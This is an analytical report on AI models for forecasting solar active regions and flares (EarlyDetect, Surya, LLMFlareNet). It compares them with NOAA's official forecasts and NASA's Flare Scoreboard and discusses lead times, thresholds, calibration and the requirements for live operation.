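On 14 August 2026, NASA and the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) announced the same model for predicting new regions, and both linked to the same paper. NASA credited the model to its COFFIES centre, which studies how flows and magnetic fields inside the Sun affect its surface and atmosphere, and said it works up to 12 hours ahead. In *New AI Model Detects Hidden Signs of Solar Eruptions*, NJIT called it EarlyDetect and reported an average lead of nearly nine hours. Jonas Tirona, an undergraduate at NJIT, developed it with colleagues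 there, at Princeton University and at NASA's Ames Research Center.

EarlyDetect is a separate transformer with 5.8 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Surya's size. The two projects share an author, Spiridon Kasapis of Princeton, and both use data from HMI.

**How EarlyDetect works.** An active region starts to form below the Sun's surface. Scientists cannot observe its magnetic structure directly there, the NJIT physicist Alexander Kosovichev told Universe Today. But rising magnetic fields disturb the sound waves that constantly travel through the Sun's interior. *SolARED* (Kasapis, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that detected such disturbances as deep as 65,000 kilometres and found that they rise at up to one kilometre per second. At that speed, they would take about 18 hours to reach the surface from that depth.

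SolARED, the dataset behind EarlyDetect, follows 50 large active regions for ten days each, before, during and after they emerged. Kasapis and colleagues used HMI's velocity maps, taken every 45 seconds, to measure the strength of the sound waves in four frequency bands. They divided the area around each region into a grid of 81 squares and averaged the measurements within each square. EarlyDetect uses 110 hours of wave strength and magnetic field measurements from a square to predict its brightness over the next 12 hours. A sustained drop in brightness marks the emergence of a new active region.

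In the January preprint of the study, *Forecasting Continuum Intensity for Solar Active Region Emergence Prediction using Transformers*, Tirona, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained and validated the model on 41 regions and tested it on five. They subtracted the observed start of emergence from the predicted one, so a negative number means the prediction was early.

| Active region | Average over its squares (hours) | Range (hours) |
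|---|---|---|
| 13165 | −26.3 | −67 to +6 |
| 11698 | −9.8 | −70 to +61 |
| 11726 | −9.4 | −31 to +18 |
| 13183 | +4.8 | +1 to +9 |
| 13179 | +17.0 | +14 to +21 |

The overall average is 4.73 hours early, with three regions early and two late. Because there are only five regions and they differ so much, the average is uncertain by about seven hours and could easily be zero. It also depends heavily on the five squares where the prediction was more than 40 hours early or late. Without them, the average would be about five hours late.

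The measure also favours early predictions. The model forecasts 12 hours ahead, so an alarm 70 hours before a region appeared looks more like a false alarm, but the average counts it as a long lead. Tirona and colleagues also designed the training to penalise late predictions but not early ones. EarlyDetect raised false alarms in three of the 14 squares where nothing emerged, while an older and much smaller network did so in one. Tirona and colleagues accept this in exchange for earlier warnings.

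Results from that older type of network also show how unstable the lead times are. In *Solar Active Regions Emergence Prediction Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2024), an earlier version predicted the emergence of region 13179 five hours ahead, while EarlyDetect was 17 hours late.

IT之家's *探索太阳风暴早期预警* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that the published version of the study gives a longer average lead time of 9.24 hours and that EarlyDetect is not yet in operation. The 12 hours in NASA's announcement match the length of the model's forecast, not the warning time it typically provides.

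Surya cannot use the sound waves as EarlyDetect does, because waves in the four frequency bands take about three to eight minutes to complete a cycle and Surya receives two velocity maps an hour apart. It also has no access to the previous four and a half days of data. The magnetic maps may still contain useful signs of emergence, as the network described by Upendran and Díaz Baso suggests. Fine-tuning Surya on emergence would test how useful those signs are.

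## Live forecasting and whether Surya is used in it

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published live test of Surya, and no official forecaster has announced that it uses the model. All of Surya's published flare results come from past observations, whose outcomes were already known. Other forecasters issue a probability before the day begins, and a live version of Surya would have to beat their record.

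### How NOAA makes its forecasts

The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center in Boulder, Colorado, issues the official US forecasts. They give the probability of at least one M-class flare, and of at least one X-class flare, for each of the next three days. Satellite operators, airlines, radar operators and defence agencies rely on them. The Center does not describe its method on its website, but Camporeale and Berger outline it from an earlier study:

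1. Forecasters put each active region into a McIntosh class, which depends on the appearance of its sunspots.
2. They look up how often regions of that class have flared in the past.
3. They raise or lower this probability according to how the region is changing, its recent flares and their own judgement.
4. They combine the regions into one probability for the whole visible disk.
5. They may adjust the result for regions that have just rotated out of view or are about to return, and consult other models.

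To illustrate the fourth step, suppose three regions have 30%, 20% and 10% chances of flaring, independently of each other. The chance that at least one flares is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 50%.

The forecasters issue a first version of the next day's forecast at 22:00 UTC, publish the official forecast at 00:30 and update it at 12:30. The third and fifth steps use information that Surya's classifier does not receive, such as a region's recent flares.

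### The record since 1998

Camporeale and Berger began their study after a representative of the Dutch defence ministry told one of them that the ministry routinely used the forecasts and assumed somebody regularly checked them. The last comprehensive check they could find covered 1996 to 2008.

They compared the forecasts with persistence and with three statistical methods that use only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare. They retrained these methods every month on earlier data, as a live forecaster would have to. They also averaged the simple methods into a single forecast. The table shows results for one day ahead. "Area" is the area under the ROC curve, and "best TSS" is the TSS at the threshold that maximises it.

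| Forecast | Area, M-class | Best TSS, M-class | Area, X-class | Best TSS, X-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Average of simple methods | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform these baselines. That is fair at a threshold of 50%, where the official forecasts caught only 8% of X-class days and persistence caught 21%, but it is too harsh as a general conclusion. The official forecasts have the largest area for both classes at all three forecast lengths, and the highest TSS when each method uses its best threshold. For M-class flares, though, their lead over two easily available numbers is very small.

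The best thresholds for the official forecasts were 20% for M-class flares and 5% for X-class flares. Camporeale and Berger take such low values as a sign of poor calibration, because they expect a well-calibrated forecast to do best near 50%. This is not true of TSS. Suppose a period has P flare days and N quiet days, and a forecaster considers adding an alarm on a day with a true flare probability of p. On average, the alarm raises the share of flares caught by p/P and the share of quiet days wrongly flagged by (1 − p)/N. TSS therefore improves when

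p/P > (1 − p)/N, or p > P/(P + N)

The best threshold for a calibrated forecast is the share of days with a flare. That share was 20.6% for M-class flares and 2.6% for X-class flares, so good calibration would produce a threshold of 20% for M-class flares. The 5% threshold for X-class flares is also reasonable, because the forecasters choose from a short list of values that starts with 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

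A direct check of calibration compares each stated probability with how often flares followed. M-class forecasts for the next day were well calibrated. Those for three days ahead were too high, and when they gave an 80% chance, flares followed only about 60% of the time. X-class forecasts above 20% were also too high.

Camporeale and Berger then looked at two situations that matter for astronauts. The first was an X-class flare after more than 30 days without one. With the 5% threshold, the official forecasts caught 56 of 66 such flare days but raised 1,257 false alarms, about 96% of their alarms. Persistence would have missed all 66 days. Camporeale and Berger call the official forecasts' ten misses unacceptable for human spaceflight.

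The second situation was the three days after an X-class flare, when mission planners want to know whether it is safe to go outside. The forecasts warned of another X-class flare on 576 of the 614 days that had none. Many of these false alarms are due to the threshold, which triggers a warning when the forecast probability reaches 5%. Another X-class flare occurred on about 20% of the days in this group, so the forecast probability will rarely be below 5%.

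### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The right threshold depends on the user. If a missed flare costs k times as much as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile when

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + k)

A user who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should act when the forecast probability reaches 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 20%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The next table applies this to the M-class forecasts from 1998 to 2024, using counts calculated from Camporeale and Berger's percentages. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1.

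| Forecast | Flare days missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, 50% threshold | 950 | 660 | 1,610 | 5,410 |
| Official, 20% threshold | 280 | 2,210 | 2,490 | 3,610 |
| Persistence | 870 | 870 | 1,740 | 5,220 |

Acting on the official forecasts costs less than acting on persistence in both cases, if the user picks a suitable threshold. Users can choose a threshold because the forecasts are probabilities rather than a plain yes or no, and a comparison at a single threshold doesn't show this advantage.

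Some users care most about forecasts of no flare. *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods, I* (2016) reports on a workshop about these "all-clear" forecasts, which NASA's radiation group for astronauts and the Center sponsored. These users need forecasts that very rarely miss a flare. In the outside test, Surya missed 43% of flaring cases but raised relatively few false alarms, so at that threshold it would suit users for whom false alarms are a serious problem.

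### NASA's flare scoreboard

Developers who want to test a model live can post its forecasts on the Flare Scoreboard, which NASA runs at its Community Coordinated Modeling Center (CCMC). The project started as a collaboration with Sophie Murray of the UK Met Office and other researchers. According to CCMC's *Real-time Forecasting Methods Validation*, each entry must include the probabilities of M- and X-class flares for the whole disk, the time of issue, and the start and end of the forecast period. Forecasts for single regions are optional. The site accepts forecasts from people as well as models, shows them side by side, and keeps them in a database.

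A forecast posted in advance is stronger evidence than a test on old data, because developers who already know the outcome can choose dates, thresholds or model versions that make their results look better, even without meaning to. *Community-wide Space Weather Scoreboards* stresses the importance of testing before an event begins. The scoreboard also accepts forecasts for past dates, but CCMC's *Visual Schema for JSON files submitted to the Flare Scoreboard* requires developers to label them as historical.

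Shao and colleagues call the scoreboard the most authoritative benchmark in flare prediction, but the models on it are still hard to rank because their forecasts differ. Some models forecast only M-class flares, while others include X-class flares in the same probability. The forecasts also come in different formats, as Karanjit and Pandey note in *A Cross-Model Validation Framework for Solar Flare Forecasting*, and they wrote software to convert them into one dataset.

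The models' probabilities are not on a common scale. One model on the scoreboard, MAG4, labels any probability of 18% or more as "high". *Large Model Driven Solar Activity AI Forecaster* (2025) compared a new AI model with several live forecasts. It used a threshold of 30% for NOAA's full-disk forecasts and 40% for those of a model called ASSA, because these values gave the best TSS.

### Two recent comparisons with the scoreboard

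Two 2026 studies, both led from Jiangsu University of Science and Technology in China, compared forecasts from the scoreboard with new models that predict whether an active region will produce an M+ flare within 24 hours. Neither study included Surya.

The January study, *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026), introduced LLMFlareNet, which is built on BERT, a language model from 2018. It takes ten magnetic measurements of a solar region, repeated 40 times over a day, instead of text. Li and colleagues froze most of BERT and trained only about 52,000 of the model's 46 million parameters. They also tested the model with random weights in place of BERT's pretrained ones, a kind of control missing for Surya. On older data, this lowered the TSS from 0.720 to 0.686, a smaller difference than the variation between test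 sets.

The comparison used forecasts for 275 region-days between February 2022 and June 2024, 20 of which had an M+ flare. Few scoreboard models had forecasts for all of these cases, so whatever forecasts were available for each region were averaged.

| | LLMFlareNet | Scoreboard average |
|---|---|---|
| Flaring cases caught, out of 20 | 17 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 255 quiet cases | 71 | 51 |
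| TSS | 0.571 | 0.500 |
| HSS | 0.222 | 0.245 |
| Precision | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues write that their system, LLMFlareNet, significantly outperforms the scoreboard. Its TSS is higher because it caught three more flaring cases, but its HSS and precision are lower. Its lead over SolarFlareNet, another automatic system, is more convincing. On a larger set with 84 flaring cases, LLMFlareNet caught 74 with roughly 210 false alarms, while SolarFlareNet caught 37 with roughly 180.

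*Prediction of Major Solar Flares Using Interpretable Class-dependent Reward Framework* (Wu, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes a different way of handling rare flares. During training, the model gained 10 points for correctly predicting a flare and 4 for correctly predicting no flare, and lost 20 for a false alarm and 15 for a miss. On 86 regions from April 2023 to July 2024, its TSS was 0.635, compared with 0.633 for the scoreboard average. The same network without the rewards scored 0.652, so the rewards did not help on these regions.

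The model's clear lead came from a smaller set of 39 regions, where it scored 0.968 and the scoreboard average scored 0.853. Only five of those regions flared. Missing even one would have limited the score to 0.8, so the scoreboard average must have caught all five. Its score corresponds to five false alarms among the 34 quiet regions, while the new model averaged about one, so the whole lead comes from a difference of about four false alarms.

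Both studies chose each forecast's threshold after the event, using the test cases themselves, which a live forecaster cannot do. In the second study, the best thresholds on the 86 regions were 85% for the reward model and 5% for the scoreboard average, so a user who applied 50% to both would have seen very different results. Nobody issued the scoreboard average as a forecast, and the best single model on the scoreboard may do better or worse than the average. Neither study shows that AI is clearly better than the live forecasts.

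### Surya's status

Surya does not seem to be on the scoreboard. NASA's directory of submitted forecasts had no folder called Surya in spring 2026, although the developers could have used another name. Some folders had not changed since 2016, so a folder would not prove that a model was still running.

NASA also describes Surya's use in live forecasting as something for the future. It calls Surya "a major step towards the use of AI for operational space weather prediction" and says the model can provide early warnings to satellite operators, but names no operator that receives them. NASA describes the flare results as preliminary, and the developers call their classifiers proofs of concept.

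The most informative source is a May 2026 article by Guhathakurta, SDO's program scientist and a co-author of the Surya paper. Guhathakurta lists several ways forecasters already use SDO. Its magnetic maps help NOAA estimate flare probabilities and are an input to WSA-Enlil, the Center's main physical model of the solar wind. Guhathakurta describes Surya only as a model that researchers can adapt to flare prediction and other tasks, and writes that such models "may eventually support" continuous monitoring of space weather. NASA or NOAA could still be testing Surya internally without announcing it.

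Other AI flare models already run live. Shao and colleagues describe DeFN, which downloads new data and updates its forecast every six hours. Keio SMILab's public page, *Operational Solar Flare AI Prediction Model*, shows a forecast for the next 24 hours from a model that uses solar images at several wavelengths, and reports the model's performance over the past month. Surya's trained flare classifiers are public, so a group with enough computing power could set up a similar page.

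In the outside test, Surya caught 57% of flaring cases, while persistence caught 53% over the same period. If the same shares applied to whole days, Surya would catch only four more flare days than persistence in a year with 100 of them. A live trial would need several active years to distinguish a lead of that size from luck.

### What live use would require

Surya needs two complete sets of 13 images, taken an hour apart, for each forecast. About 6% of the sets in its archive are missing or were discarded for poor quality. If the gaps fell at random, nearly 12% of forecasts would lack one or both sets (1 − 0.94²). Real gaps tend to cluster, which lowers the figure but makes each interruption longer. A live system would need a rule for these interruptions, such as reusing an older forecast. Hoang, Chataut and Pandey built a live system for another flare model, and in *Operational Verification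 of Deep Learning* they list better handling of failed data requests among their next steps.

Delays in receiving images matter little for a 24-hour forecast, which still covers 23 hours if the images arrive an hour late, but they matter far more for the two-hour image predictions. In the developers' main example, from January 2015, the last input came only about 12 minutes before the flare, so a longer delay would have left no warning.

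Once a flare has started, X-ray data are a better source. *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-class flares take 12.4 minutes on average to reach their peak and X-class flares 17.5 minutes. The paper's model first estimates the peak's strength three minutes after the flare starts, then updates the estimate every minute. Surya's training data have one set of images every 12 minutes, so an M-class flare could almost reach its peak before the next set is taken.

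The magnetic maps are a separate problem. Surya's developers trained it on an archive that they cleaned and aligned long after the observations, while a live system has to use the preliminary maps that HMI's processing centre releases first. Forecasting from preliminary maps is possible in principle, since the research company NWRA's forecasting system, DAFFS, runs on preliminary maps of the full magnetic field, although it was designed for them. Surya's operators could run the model on both versions of the maps for the same hours and check how often the forecast changes.

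They would also have to calibrate the probabilities. The outside researchers fine-tuned Surya on equal numbers of flaring and quiet cases, which makes flares look too common. If the model is otherwise well calibrated, a simple correction is

true odds = model's odds × (flaring cases / quiet cases)

Odds are the probability of a flare divided by the probability of no flare, so an output of 80% means odds of 4. In a period when 160 of 1,000 cases have flares, the corrected odds are 4 × 160/840, or 0.76, which is a probability of 43%. When only 20 of 1,000 cases have flares, the same output is corrected to about 8%. The correction therefore has to change with the solar cycle, and operators have to estimate the current flare rate without knowing how many flares will follow. Users could then choose a threshold based on their own costs.

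The last requirement is a working satellite. SDO is in its 17th year, and Guhathakurta's timeline shows it operating without interruption through 2025, with funding from NASA's Living With a Star program. If SDO failed, no other observatory could directly replace it, because Surya's first layer takes 13 particular channels as input. Li and colleagues mention China's Advanced Space-based Solar Observatory as a newer source of images at several wavelengths, but Surya would need retraining to use them, as it did for the helium images.

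NOAA's forecasters depend less on a single satellite. They can classify sunspots from other telescopes, and NOAA's own weather satellites record the flares.
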